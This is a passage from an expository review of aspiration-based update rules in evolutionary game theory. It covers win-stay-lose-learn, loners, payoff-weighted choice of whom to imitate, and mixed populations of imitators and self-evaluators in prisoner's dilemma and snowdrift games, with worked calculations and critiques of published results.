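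A square of four defectors inside a cluster is less secure. Each earns 2b and is dissatisfied if b < 2A, while the surrounding cooperators earn 3 and are satisfied if A ≤ 0.75. The cooperators can then take over some of the square, but a defector left with three or four cooperating neighbours is satisfied again and keeps defecting, so cooperation gets close to 1 at A = 0.6 but does not necessarily reach it.

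Satisfaction and cooperation do not always go together. At A = 0.2, more than 90% of players are satisfied although fewer than half cooperate, because one cooperating neighbour is enough to satisfy a defector. At A = 0.4, the share of satisfied players drops at b = 1.6, even though a higher temptation makes each defector easier to satisfy. Defectors with one cooperating neighbour stop switching to cooperation at this point, while cooperators with one cooperating neighbour still switch to defection. This leaves fewer cooperators, and since players earn payoffs only from cooperating neighbours, fewer players are satisfied.

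Liu and colleagues also calculated the results with a pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbouring players cooperate or defect together instead of simulating every player. It reproduced the value 0.5 exactly at A = 0, and it also reproduced the jump at A = 0.4. It was less accurate for A above 0.5, where large clusters matter, because pairs of neighbours describe such clusters poorly.

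### A block of four cooperators

To find out how cooperation spreads from a few players, they also started with small groups of cooperators in a population of defectors.

| Cooperators at the start | Each earns | They are satisfied if |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | A = 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1 | A ≤ 0.25 |
| A 2 × 2 block | 2 | A ≤ 0.5 |
| Two adjacent lines across the lattice | 3 | A ≤ 0.75 |

The 2 × 2 block can freeze, grow or die. Each of the eight defectors along its sides touches one cooperator and earns b.

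If A ≤ b/4, these defectors and the cooperators are all satisfied. Defectors farther away earn nothing, but they have no cooperator to copy. The block therefore never changes.

If b/4 < A ≤ 0.5, the cooperators are still satisfied but the defectors beside them are not. Take A = 0.4 and b = 1.2, so every player wants a payoff of 1.6. A defector beside the block picks its cooperating neighbour with probability 1/4 and then almost certainly copies it, because that neighbour earns 2. If only one of the two defectors along a side switches, it earns 1, is dissatisfied and soon goes back to defecting. If both switch in the same step, each has two cooperating neighbours, earns 2 and keeps cooperating permanently. This happens on a given side with probability 1/16 per step, and on at least one of the four sides with probability about 23%. Cooperators therefore spread, and in the simulations they ended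 up clearly outnumbering the defectors.

This growth relies on simultaneous updating. If players took turns, the first defector to switch would raise the payoff of the defector next to it from 1.2 to 2.4, and that second defector would be satisfied and keep defecting. Liu and colleagues report that their results also hold when players update in random order, but for a single block this is hard to reconcile with these payoffs, at least if the block is to grow into a solid cluster.

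Defectors next to two cooperators also limit cooperation in the simultaneous version. They earn 2b, which is more than 2, so they are satisfied for any A up to 0.5. The cluster of cooperators grows past them while they keep defecting, which helps explain why cooperation stops at about 0.7 when A = 0.4.

If A > 0.5, the four cooperators in the block are dissatisfied with their payoff of 2. A new cooperator on one side of the block raises the neighbouring defector's payoff to 2b, and the corner cooperator next to that defector may then copy the defector's strategy. In the simulations the block died out.

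Larger clusters can still grow when A is above 0.5, because the cooperators along a flat side earn 3. Consider a new row of cooperators forming along such a side when A = 0.6 and b = 1.1. The cooperator at the end of the row earns 2, and the defector just beyond it earns 2.2. Both aspire to 2.4, so both are dissatisfied. In each step the cooperator switches with probability 0.22 and the defector with probability 0.28, mainly by copying the cooperator below it, who earns 3. The row therefore tends to lengthen, but slowly. Once b reaches 1.2, the defector earns at least 2.4 and never switches, so the row shrinks. A random start contains some clusters large enough to grow, so cooperation can become nearly universal at A = 0.6 even though a block of four cooperators would die out.

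### How much is only the starting mix

At A = 0 no player is ever dissatisfied, so no player ever imitates. The final cooperator share of 0.5 is therefore the initial share, and starting with 10% cooperators would have given 10%.

The value 0.47 at A = 0.2 has a similar origin. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, point out that the only cooperators who switch are those with four defecting neighbours. In a random half-and-half start these are ½ × (½)⁴ = 1/32 of all players, and ½ − 1/32 ≈ 0.47. Their departure does not affect any other cooperator, since they had no cooperating neighbours, so the process ends there. If a share x₀ cooperates at the start, the final share for any A above 0 and up to 0.25 is

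x = x₀[1 − (1 − x₀)⁴]

which gives 3.4% for x₀ = 0.1 and just under 90% for x₀ = 0.9.

When b ≥ 4A, a defector with at least one cooperating neighbour is satisfied, and a defector with none has no cooperator to copy. So no defector ever becomes a cooperator, and cooperation can only fall from its starting level. At A = 0.4 and b above 1.6, for example, the only cooperators that survive started in groups where each member had at least two cooperating neighbours. In a random start, 2 × 2 squares of cooperators alone contain about 19% of all players.

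The rule raises cooperation above its initial level only when A is between b/4 and 0.75. Cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.7 at A = 0.4 and to nearly 1 at A = 0.6. This is a gain over ordinary Fermi imitation, under which cooperators die out by b = 1.05 when K = 0.1. But Liu and colleagues overstate this benefit when they call it independent of the initial conditions. In their own tests, a lone cooperator died out for every A above 0, and a block of four grew only when A was between b/4 and 0.5.

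### When aspirations adapt

The gain also depends on players keeping the same modest aspiration level as their payoffs rise. Shi and colleagues dropped this assumption and moved each player's aspiration level 1% of the way towards its latest payoff in every step. They kept nearly everything else the same, including K = 0.1 and the half-and-half start, and ran each setting 20 times for 100,000 steps on a 100 × 100 lattice. The starting values below are their aspiration levels divided by four, because theirs are totals over four games.

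| Starting A | Cooperators, fixed aspirations | Cooperators, adapting aspirations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | about 0.7 for b up to 1.6 | almost none for b below 1.6, over 0.2 above |
| 0.6 | nearly 1 for b up to 1.2 | almost none for any b above 1 |

When A starts at 0.4 and b = 1.2, cooperation first falls, as it does with fixed aspirations. The surviving cooperators form clusters, which spread until they cover most of the lattice at around step 100. But a player inside a cluster earns 4 in every step, so its aspiration level climbs from 1.6 towards 4, passing 3 after 88 steps. From then on, a single defecting neighbour makes the player dissatisfied by reducing its payoff to 3. The player then copies the defector, which leaves its other neighbours with 3 as well, and defection spreads through the clusters.

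The first defector comes from a player with three defecting neighbours and one cooperating neighbour. That player earns 1 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. Both are below 1.6, so it keeps switching strategy. A neighbouring defector with three other cooperating neighbours earns 4.8 when that player cooperates and 3.6 when it defects. The defector's aspiration level rises above 3.6, so it too becomes dissatisfied and starts switching strategy, which unsettles the cooperators around it. In 100 runs for each starting mix, cooperators had a chance of surviving only if they made up more than 95% of the population at the start, and were certain to survive only above 99%.

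If b is 1.6 or more, the player with one cooperating neighbour is content to defect and the back-and-forth never begins. Cooperators survive at a little over 0.2, so more of them remain than under a weaker temptation. They are the frozen remnant described above, whose clusters never grow, and their share is close to the 19% of players in complete squares.

When the starting A is between 0.5 and 0.75, larger groups of dissatisfied players have to form before the collapse can begin. In Shi and colleagues' examples, nine such players were enough at b = 1.7, but sixteen were needed at b = 1.2. When A starts above 0.75, one defector in a population of cooperators is enough to start the collapse.

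Rising aspirations did less harm to Masuda and Nakamura's pairs of players, who could try cooperating again after a mistake. A dissatisfied player on the lattice can only copy others, so once the cooperators have gone, nobody can learn to cooperate, even if everyone is dissatisfied with a payoff of 0.

### When players may abstain

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with voluntary participation*, return to fixed aspirations and add a third strategy, the loner, which refuses to play. A loner and each of its neighbours receive 0.3 from their interaction, so a loner always earns 1.2 in total and is satisfied if A ≤ 0.3. Each strategy starts with a third of the lattice.

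The threshold formula gains a term. A defector with n cooperating neighbours and m loners among its neighbours earns nb + 0.3m, so the jumps in b move to

b = (4A − 0.3m)/n

With A = 0.5, one cooperator and one loner this gives 1.7, which is where cooperation changed abruptly in the simulations.

At low A the outcome is again mostly the starting mix. Cooperators made up 0.33 of the population at A = 0 and 0.31 at A = 0.15. The second figure can also be calculated by counting. A cooperator needs a payoff of 0.6 to be satisfied and falls short only if it has no cooperating neighbours and at most one loner, which happens with probability 5/81. Satisfied cooperators therefore start as one third of 76/81 of the population, or 0.313. At A = 0.3 about 40% cooperated. The share fell again as A rose to 0.5, and when b was above about 1.2 it was highest for A between 0.5 and 0.75.

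Abstention makes the most difference when aspirations are high. For A above 0.75, cooperation disappears without loners, but with them 18% of players still cooperated. The three strategies replace one another in a cycle. Defectors do well among cooperators, but they earn nothing from each other, so loners replace them. Clusters of cooperators then replace the loners, because cooperators earn 1 from each other and loners earn only 0.3. At A = 0.4 and moderate b, though, cooperation was below the 0.7 that Liu and colleagues found without loners, partly because only a third of the players cooperated at the start.

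Loners can also prevent the collapse that adapting aspirations cause. In *Effects of Dynamic-Win-Stay-Lose-Learn model with voluntary participation in social dilemma* (2021), Shi and colleagues combined loners with aspirations that moved 5% of the way towards the latest payoff. For a starting A of 0.3 or less, all three strategies survived in shares that did not depend on b. At A = 0.2, the shares were 29% cooperators, 44% loners and 27% defectors. Above 0.3, cooperators and loners took over most of the lattice and defectors remained few, even when b was close to 2, though the share of cooperators fell as b rose.

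With a starting A of 0.4 and b = 1.6, loners at first earn less than they want and many of them switch, so defectors briefly gain. Aspirations then drop, and players who have earned little become satisfied with a payoff of 1.2. Those of them who abstain never change strategy again. Regions of loners give defectors nobody to exploit, while cooperators survive in small clusters and expand once the defectors around them are dissatisfied. The lattice settles after about 2,000 steps.

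The result depends on the starting proportions of the strategies and on how the players are arranged. With 90% cooperators, 9% defectors and 1% loners, the loners died out before their aspirations had fallen, and defectors took over. With 9% cooperators, 90% defectors and 1% loners, the cooperators died out first and most players ended up abstaining. In two runs with 10% cooperators, 10% loners and 80% defectors, cooperators vanished when defectors separated them from the loners, but spread when cooperators and loners shared the same clusters. Abstention therefore protects cooperators only if there are loners nearby early on.

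In another variant, from *Exit Option Induced by Win-Stay-Lose-Leave Rule Provides Another Route* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2020), players can leave a game that is going badly for them. In *Aspiration-dependent strategy persistence promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2019), how persistently players keep a strategy depends on their aspirations.

### The snowdrift game

There seems to be no published test of win-stay-lose-learn in the snowdrift game. The closest is *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Amaral, Wardil and colleagues, 2016), which includes the snowdrift game on square and scale-free networks. Its dissatisfied players, however, switch strategy instead of copying a neighbour. In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues), dissatisfied players also switch, with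 a fixed probability, when the other strategy would give a higher payoff against their current neighbours. Cooperation levels in that model differed greatly from those under replicator dynamics.

The same threshold calculation is more favourable to cooperators in the snowdrift game. With the rescaled payoffs, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns 4(1 − r) + rn and a defector earns n(1 + r). Even a cooperator among four defectors earns 4(1 − r), so if A ≤ 1 − r, no cooperator is ever dissatisfied and the share of cooperators cannot fall. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator among four defectors earns nothing, so there is no such guarantee for any A above 0.

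When r = 0.5 and A = 0.5, every player aspires to a payoff of 2. A defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 1.5, and if it compares itself with that neighbour, who earns at least 2, it switches with probability above 0.99. The new cooperator also earns at least 2, so it keeps cooperating. A single cooperator can therefore start an invasion, whereas the prisoner's dilemma requires a block of four. The spread stops at defectors with two cooperating neighbours, because these defectors earn 3 and are satisfied.

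From a random half-and-half start, 34% of all players are defectors with two or more cooperating neighbours. They never change, so the final share of cooperators must lie between 50% and 66%. Ordinary Fermi imitators in a well-mixed population would settle at 50% cooperation for this r, and on a lattice they often cooperate less. Imitating only when dissatisfied should therefore help cooperators in this example too, but it would take a simulation to find where between the two limits the share settles and whether the gain persists when aspirations adapt.

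## Aspiration in the choice of whom to copy

In one group of models, "aspiration" means how strongly a player favours successful neighbours when choosing whom to copy, not the payoff that would satisfy it. A player with no aspiration considers copying a neighbour picked at random, as under the ordinary Fermi rule, while a player with very high aspiration considers the neighbour who earns most. Liu, Wang and Dai (2023), in *How do the joint effects of aspiration and social influence promote cooperation*, point out that researchers use the word in both senses. These models have no threshold A, so every player reconsiders its strategy however well it is doing.

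### Picking a neighbour by payoff

Wang and Perc (2010), in *Aspiring to the fittest and promotion of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, split imitation into two steps. Player i first picks one neighbour j with probability

exp(wP_j) / Σ exp(wP_n)

where the sum runs over all of i's neighbours n. It then copies j with the usual Fermi probability. The parameter w is the strength of the preference. At w = 0 all neighbours are equally likely, at positive w the better-paid ones are more likely, and at negative w the worse-paid ones are.

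They use the donation game, rescaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. With d = c/(b − c), a defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 + d, and the cooperator gets −d. They write r for d, but this r is not the cost ratio of the snowdrift game. Players add up their payoffs from four neighbours, so a defector earns 4d more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours.

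With d = 0.03 and K = 0.1, a player on the flat side of a large cluster of cooperators who has just switched to cooperation earns only 0.91. The cooperator below it now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4. The defectors to its left and right earn 2.06 each, and the defector above earns 1.03. At w = 1 the weights are e^4 ≈ 54.6, e^2.06 ≈ 7.85 (twice) and e^1.03 ≈ 2.80, which add up to 73.1. The player therefore picks the cooperator below with probability 54.6/73.1 ≈ 0.75.

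| Neighbour | Payoff | w = −0.2 | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator below | 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| Defector on the left | 2.06 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
| Defector on the right | 2.06 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
| Defector above | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| Chance that the newcomer goes back to defecting | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.24 | below 0.001 |

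The newcomer would readily copy any of the three defectors, because they all have higher payoffs than it does. The preference protects it by making it more likely to pick the cooperator, whose payoff is higher still. The same preference helps the row to lengthen. The defector on the left has one neighbour with a high payoff, the cooperator below it, and copies that neighbour with probability 0.25 at w = 0 and 0.76 at w = 1.

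### A fall, then a recovery

At K = 0.1 and w = 0, cooperators on the square lattice die out once d exceeds 0.022, so they survive only if the benefit of cooperation is at least about 46 times its cost. Wang and Perc found that this limit rises steadily with w and levels off near d = 0.35, where the benefit is just under four times the cost. When w was negative, cooperators did worse than under random choice. The preference had the same effects on scale-free networks and on random networks in which every player has the same number of links.

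They were surprised by the gain, since defectors usually earn more than neighbouring cooperators, and a preference for copying high earners should help defectors spread. It does at first, because when cooperators and defectors start in equal numbers at random positions, the highest-earning of a player's four neighbours is a defector roughly two times in three. At d = 0.03, cooperators fell to little more than 20% of the population in the early steps, and they fell further at larger w. They then died out at w = 0 but recovered to more than 80% at w = 4.

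Wang and Perc attribute the recovery to a negative feedback. Defectors quickly use up the cooperators they can exploit, and their payoffs fall, while the few surviving clusters of cooperators keep high payoffs. Inside a cluster, they argue, the neighbour with the highest payoff is almost always another cooperator, so defectors cannot invade.

A lone defector is a partial exception. At d = 0.03 it earns 4.12, slightly more than the 4 that a surrounded cooperator earns, and each of its neighbours picks it with probability 0.35 at w = 4, up from 0.25 at w = 0. But once one neighbour has copied it, each of the two defectors earns only 3.09, while the cooperators around them still have neighbours who earn 4. At w = 4, those cooperators pick a defector only about 1% of the time. In one Monte Carlo step, the average number of them who start defecting is about 0.05, and the average number of defectors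 who go back to cooperating is 0.30. At w = 0 these averages are 1.15 and 0.35, so the pair grows. Being copied thus makes a successful defector less likely to be picked, which does not happen to a successful cooperator. The lone defector earns too much to change, which may be why some defectors remain even at w = 4.

As w grows without limit and K goes to zero, the rule becomes the unconditional imitation that Nowak and May used. The parameter w thus links that rule, which Roca and colleagues found greatly raises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, to the ordinary Fermi rule, which they found hardly raises it.

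### Rivals next door and rivals two links away

Theory for weak selection shows why the choice among neighbours matters more than the comparison with oneself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, studied the donation game on networks where every player has k links. They asked when a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than the reverse. In a large population with k = 4, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must exceed these values:

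| Payoffs the player compares | Ratio b/c needed |
|---|---|
| Its own and one random neighbour's | no ratio is enough |
| Its own and two neighbours' | 10 |
| Its own and three neighbours' | 7 |
| Its own and all four neighbours' | 6 |
| Two or more neighbours', ignoring its own | 4 |

A cooperator helps its neighbours. If players compare themselves with a neighbour, the cooperator competes with the players it has just helped. If a player instead chooses which of two neighbours to copy, those neighbours compete with each other, but they are two links apart and neither directly receives the other's help. A player who ignores its own payoff needs to look at only two neighbours, and looking at more makes no difference.

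Wang and Perc's rule contains both kinds of comparison. When players respond only weakly to payoffs in both steps, the same method gives the condition

b/c > k[1 + 1/(wK)]

for positive w in a large population. With four neighbours and wK = 1, for example, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. At w = 0 no ratio is enough, and as K grows the requirement falls towards k. The formula does not apply at K = 0.1, where players respond strongly, but it does suggest that noise in the second step should help cooperators, because it weakens the comparison with oneself.

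Without the preference for neighbors with high payoffs, cooperators on the square lattice tolerate the highest cost d at K ≈ 0.37. At w = 2, Wang and Perc instead found a value of K at which this limit on d was lowest, and above it the limit rose until K passed 4. They suggest that the preference acts as if it linked players into the overlapping triangles of the Kagome lattice. But on the Kagome lattice the limit falls steadily as K rises, so the two cases share only the lack of an optimal K. The two-step rule offers a simpler explanation. At very large K, a player has a one-half chance of copying the neighbor it picks, whatever its own payoff, but it still tends to pick neighbors with high payoffs.

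Wang and Perc did not test the snowdrift game. Ohtsuki and Nowak's theory for random networks covers players who choose among their neighbours by payoff and ignore their own, and for the rescaled snowdrift payoffs it gives

x = 1 − r + (k + 1 − 2r)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

up to a maximum of 1. With four links and r = 0.6, 78% cooperate, compared with 30% under pairwise comparison and 40% in a well-mixed population. The added term is positive for every r, so the network now always helps cooperators, at least under weak selection.

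In public goods games, Wang and colleagues report that the advantage of ignoring one's own payoff can reverse on networks with few triangles. By their formula, this happens only on networks with fewer than (k² + k + 2)/2 players, which is 11 when k = 4, so it doesn't affect large lattices.

### When only some players choose by payoff

Perc and Wang (2010), in *Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, divided the population into two fixed groups. A fraction v of the players have a preference of strength u, and the rest pick a neighbour at random. The game is the same, with d = 0.02 and K = 0.1, values just inside the range where cooperators survive without any preference.

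When the preference was weak (u = 0.25), cooperation was highest if everybody had it. At u = 1 it was highest if about half the players did, which raised the share of cooperators from 18% to 87% and the largest d at which they survived from 0.022 to 0.31. Going from half to all of the players reduced cooperation only slightly, and Perc and Wang themselves describe the tuning of v as a minor adjustment. They had also found that cooperators could survive up to d = 0.35, a higher limit than in the mixed population, when everyone had a very strong preference.

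On random regular networks and on small-world networks with a tenth of the links rewired at random, the best fraction at u = 1 was closer to 0.6, the peak was flatter, and the gains were smaller. On the square lattice, the same pattern held across different values of K. A weak preference worked best when everyone had it, and a strong one when only about half did.

Perc and Wang attribute the gain to feedback between defectors and their victims. This explains why the preference helps, but not why a mixture of players with and without it does better. Random choosers might slow the initial spread of defectors, but in the simulations a deeper initial fall in cooperation often came before a better recovery.

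The paper's text and printed formula disagree, which suggests another explanation. In the text, a player's group determines how that player chooses whom to copy. In the formula, each neighbour's payoff is multiplied by the neighbour's own parameter, so a player's group affects how likely neighbours are to choose that player. The two versions are identical when everyone or no one has the preference, but they differ for any mixture.

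Under the printed formula, a player with u = 1 (a leader) has a weight of 54.6 when its payoff is 4, while a player from the other group (a follower) always has a weight of 1. Suppose a leader has four followers as neighbours, and each follower's other neighbours are followers too. If the leader defects while all four cooperate, it earns 4.08, and each of them picks it with probability 0.95. They soon defect as well, so its payoff drops to 0 and its weight to 1. If the leader cooperates and one of the four defects, the leader still earns 2.98, and the defector picks it with probability 0.87. The defector earns 4.08 at first, so it almost never copies the leader. Once two of its other neighbours have copied it, though, it earns only 2.04 and soon goes back to cooperating, unless the leader has started defecting. Leaders therefore tend to do better by cooperating, but only if they have followers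 as neighbours. This would explain why a mixture does better than a population of only leaders or only followers, provided that the simulations used the formula as printed.

### Letting the preference evolve

In another version, Perc and Wang gave each player its own w, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.167. A player who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied its w. Within a few hundred steps, virtually all players had the same value. Cooperation ended up at about the level of a population where everyone has w = 1, so the value that spread was presumably close to 1, although only about one player in 740 starts with w above 1.

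This too fits the printed formula, under which a player with a high w is copied more often and its w spreads for that reason alone. Under the verbal description, w affects only whom a player copies, so it could spread only through that player's later payoffs.

Perc and Wang interpret the result as natural selection favouring an intermediate aspiration level. But players can only copy existing values, so the outcome cannot lie outside the starting range, and a wider range might have produced a stronger preference. They also acknowledge that the mixture that did best in the two-group version did not evolve.

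### Changing models when dissatisfied

In *Aspiration-based learning promotes cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2011) use a payoff threshold to decide whom a player learns from. A player switches to learning from someone else only if its payoff falls below its aspiration level. A satisfied player keeps learning from the same player and can still change strategy, whereas under win-stay-lose-learn, which many of the same researchers proposed a year later, a satisfied player does not imitate at all.

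On the square lattice, moderate aspiration levels produced a plateau of high cooperation, with sharp transitions at certain combinations of parameters. A plausible reason for the plateau is that, at these levels, a cooperator inside a cluster is satisfied and keeps a cooperating neighbour as its model, so it ignores a defector at the edge. With very low aspirations, players would also keep bad models, and with very high ones they would keep no model for long.

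Liu and colleagues considered both simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating. Liu, Wang and Dai summarise this model together with others. They write that moderate aspirations favour cooperation when players update simultaneously and that one-at-a-time updating inhibits cooperation, but they do not say which of the models these claims apply to.

Players can also choose whom to copy based on something other than payoff. In Wu, Xu and colleagues' *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with dynamic preferential selection*, players are more likely to consult neighbours whose strategies they have often adopted before, and this raised cooperation substantially. In *Emergence of cooperation induced by preferential learning*, which covers the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on scale-free networks, the choice depends on how many links a neighbour has. Unlike Wang and Perc's rule, neither of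 these requires a player to know every neighbour's payoff.

Liu, Wang and Dai use "aspiration" in another sense, for a built-in leaning towards cooperation or defection that decides what a player does when its payoff equals its neighbour's. They conclude that a leaning towards cooperation always promotes it. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, two neighbouring defectors surrounded by defectors both earn 0, so under this rule a defector with that leaning starts cooperating even though it has no cooperator to copy. This gives the model a steady source of new cooperators that the payoff-weighted models lack.

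## Imitators and self-evaluators in a well-mixed population

Win-stay-lose-learn merges imitation and self-evaluation into one rule, but a model can also keep the two rules separate and use both. Arefin's doctoral thesis, *A study on evolutionary game theory and mathematical epidemiology* (2022), does this in two ways for two-player games. In the first, each player has a fixed type, imitator or self-evaluator. In the second, every player uses both rules, choosing self-evaluation with probability q at each update and the Fermi rule otherwise. The two set-ups produce different amounts of cooperation.

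### When every player uses both rules

If a fraction q of all updates are self-evaluations, the share of cooperators in a large population changes at the rate

dx/dt = (1 − q) x(1 − x) tanh[β(π_C − π_D)/2] + q[(1 − x)q_D − x q_C]

The first term is the equation for imitators and the second is the one for self-evaluators, each weighted by how often players use that rule. As before, q_C and q_D are the probabilities that a self-evaluating cooperator or defector switches.

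When nobody cooperates, the imitation term is zero but the self-evaluation term is q·q_D, which is positive. Cooperators therefore never disappear as long as q is above zero.

In a donation game with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1, β = 1 and A = 1, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 and a defector earns 3x. The payoff difference is therefore always −1, and the tanh term is always −0.46. At x = 0.33, imitation alone would lower the share of cooperators by about 0.10 per Monte Carlo step, and self-evaluation alone would raise it by almost as much. With q = 0.5, these effects nearly cancel, so the population settles at about x = 0.33.

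The snowdrift example again uses the two drivers. Getting home is worth 4 and shovelling costs 2, so a cooperator earns 2 + x and a defector earns 4x. Let β = 1 and A = 2, the payoff of a driver who shovels alone. In the last column of the table, shovelling costs 3, which raises r from 1/3 to 0.6.

| Share of updates that are self-evaluations, q | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift, cost 2 | Snowdrift, cost 3 |
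|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

In every column, more self-evaluation moves the share of cooperators towards one half. This raises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and when the cost of shovelling is high, but lowers it when the cost is low. *Evolutionary game dynamics of combining the imitation and aspiration-driven update rules*, which also lets each player pick a rule at each update, reports that self-evaluation promoted cooperation in well-mixed populations in both the prisoner's dilemma and coexistence games, which include the snowdrift game. In a large population, the equation supports the claim about coexistence games only when the share of cooperators among imitators would settle below one half, which in the snowdrift game means r above one half.

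A little self-evaluation greatly increases cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. At q = 0.1, the share of cooperators is already about a third of what it is at q = 1. Imitators cannot bring back a strategy that has nearly vanished, but when almost everyone defects, there are many dissatisfied defectors who may try cooperating and few cooperators who may stop.

### A pull towards random mixing

The gain in the prisoner's dilemma occurs because self-evaluators keep switching strategies, whichever one they are using. Most players in a population of imitators defect, so most of those who switch are defectors. A defector still earns 1 more than a cooperator at every x, so players have no new reason to cooperate.

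One way to test this is to replace the self-evaluators' rule with one that ignores payoffs. In a fraction q of updates, the player could toss a coin to choose between cooperating and defecting, or always switch.

| Rule used in a fraction q of updates | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation with A = 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Coin toss | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Always switch | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

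Self-evaluators always switch strategy when their aspiration level is far above anything they can earn. Always switching produces more cooperation than self-evaluation with A = 1 at every q, and switching on a coin toss does so at every q except 0.1. At q = 0.1, cooperation is rare, and defectors earn so little that a self-evaluating defector switches about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin-tosser. Responding to payoffs therefore helps cooperation somewhat at q = 0.1, but hinders it as cooperators become more common and defectors, earning more, switch less often.

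The combined equation also rules out a cooperating majority in any prisoner's dilemma of this kind. Because defectors earn more than cooperators, both of its terms are negative when x is one half or more, so x falls whatever the values of q, β and A.

Frozen populations of strict self-evaluators don't offer a way round this, because even a small amount of imitation makes them change again. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 1.5, a cost of 0.5 and A = 0.3, the population stayed at 90% cooperators. If one update in ten is a strict imitation instead, cooperators start copying defectors, and after about 21 Monte Carlo steps only 53% still cooperate. The remaining cooperators then become dissatisfied, and the share of cooperators drops to 20%.

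The pull towards the middle can also stop cycles. Arefin examined models in which behaviour changes a shared resource. People act recklessly while the resource is abundant and more responsibly once it is depleted, so cooperation and the resource can rise and fall in turn when people imitate each other. These cycles did not appear when self-evaluation replaced imitation.

### Aspirations that adapt

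An aspiration level of A = 1 is an assumption, and Arefin also considers aspirations that change over time. Suppose each player's aspiration level drifts slowly towards what that player earns. When everyone uses the same mixture of rules, all players earn the same in the long run, so A ends up at the population's average payoff, which is 2x in the donation game above. A cooperator then always earns 1 − x less than the aspiration level, and a defector always earns x more.

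| β | q | Cooperators with A = 1 | Cooperators with A = average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Adapting aspirations hardly affect cooperation at β = 1 but reduce it a great deal at β = 10. New cooperators come from dissatisfied defectors. Defectors with a fixed aspiration level become dissatisfied as soon as cooperators are scarce, whereas those with an adapting level get used to earning little. Adaptation therefore reduces cooperation more when players respond more sharply to payoffs.

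### Fixed types and the additive property

Suppose a share q of the players always self-evaluate and the rest always imitate. *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which people differ consistently in how they gather and use information, which is a reason to model players as having fixed types.

Write x_S for the share of cooperators among self-evaluators and x_I for the share among imitators. In Arefin's version with two groups, the outcome for the whole population is the weighted average of the outcomes for each group:

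x = (1 − q)x_I + q x_S

If x_I and x_S are the levels that the groups reach in the mixed population, this is true by definition. It would be more useful to know whether x can be predicted from populations that contain only one type. If it can, nobody would need to study mixtures.

Zhou and colleagues proved a property of this stronger sort in their 2018 paper, but for a different mixture. All of their players are self-evaluators with a common aspiration level, and they differ in the function that turns a payoff gap into a probability of switching. If g_i is the function of type i, with z_i the share of players who have it, then under weak selection in two-player games

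x ≈ ½ + (β/8)(R + S − T − P) × [the average of g_i′(0)/g_i(0), weighted by z_i]

g_i(0) is the chance that a player switches when payoff and aspiration are equal, and g_i′(0) is how fast that chance rises as payoff falls below aspiration. The outcome is a weighted average because the expression in brackets is one.

A player with the Fermi function switches strategy half the time when payoff equals aspiration. A more stubborn player, with the function 1/(1 + 10e^(−u)), switches one time in eleven. In a donation game with c = 1 and β = 0.1, cooperators make up 48.7% of a population of the first type, 47.7% of a population of the second, and 48.2% of an equal mix. The stubborn players end up further from 50% cooperation because payoffs change their small chance of switching by a larger proportion.

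Additivity holds because self-evaluators barely affect one another's choices when β is small. Each player chooses almost as if by tossing a coin, so a small change in how often the others cooperate has an even smaller effect on that player's choice. The proof covers all two-strategy games with any number of players, in well-mixed populations and on regular networks.

With larger β the property is only approximate, but the error was small when Zhou and colleagues simulated five-player public goods games among 576 players, with β from 0.01 to 9 and multipliers m from 1.5 to 4.5. The weighted average was off by at most 0.02, and by at most 0.002 for β below 1. The error was largest when the two types were equally common and β was between 4 and 5. They also show that in well-mixed populations the error has no terms below β³.

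None of this carries over automatically to imitators. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their equations could handle a mixture of imitators and self-evaluators, but their theorem does not cover it, and a short calculation shows that it fails. Suppose imitators can copy anyone. Balancing the flows among imitators gives

x_I/(1 − x_I) = e^(β(π_C − π_D)) × x/(1 − x)

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, β = 1 and A = 1, a population split evenly between self-evaluators and imitators has 27% cooperators overall, with 42% among the self-evaluators and 12% among the imitators. A population of only self-evaluators has 40% cooperators and a population of only imitators has 0%, for an average of 20%. Some imitators cooperate in the mixed population because self-evaluators keep supplying cooperators for them to copy.

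Weak selection makes the discrepancy bigger. With β = 0.1 and equal numbers of imitators and self-evaluators, 46% of the population cooperates, but the average of the two pure populations is only 24%. A population of imitators eventually loses every cooperator, however small β is. In a mixed population, self-evaluators keep supplying new cooperators, which easily outweighs the imitators' weak preference for defection.

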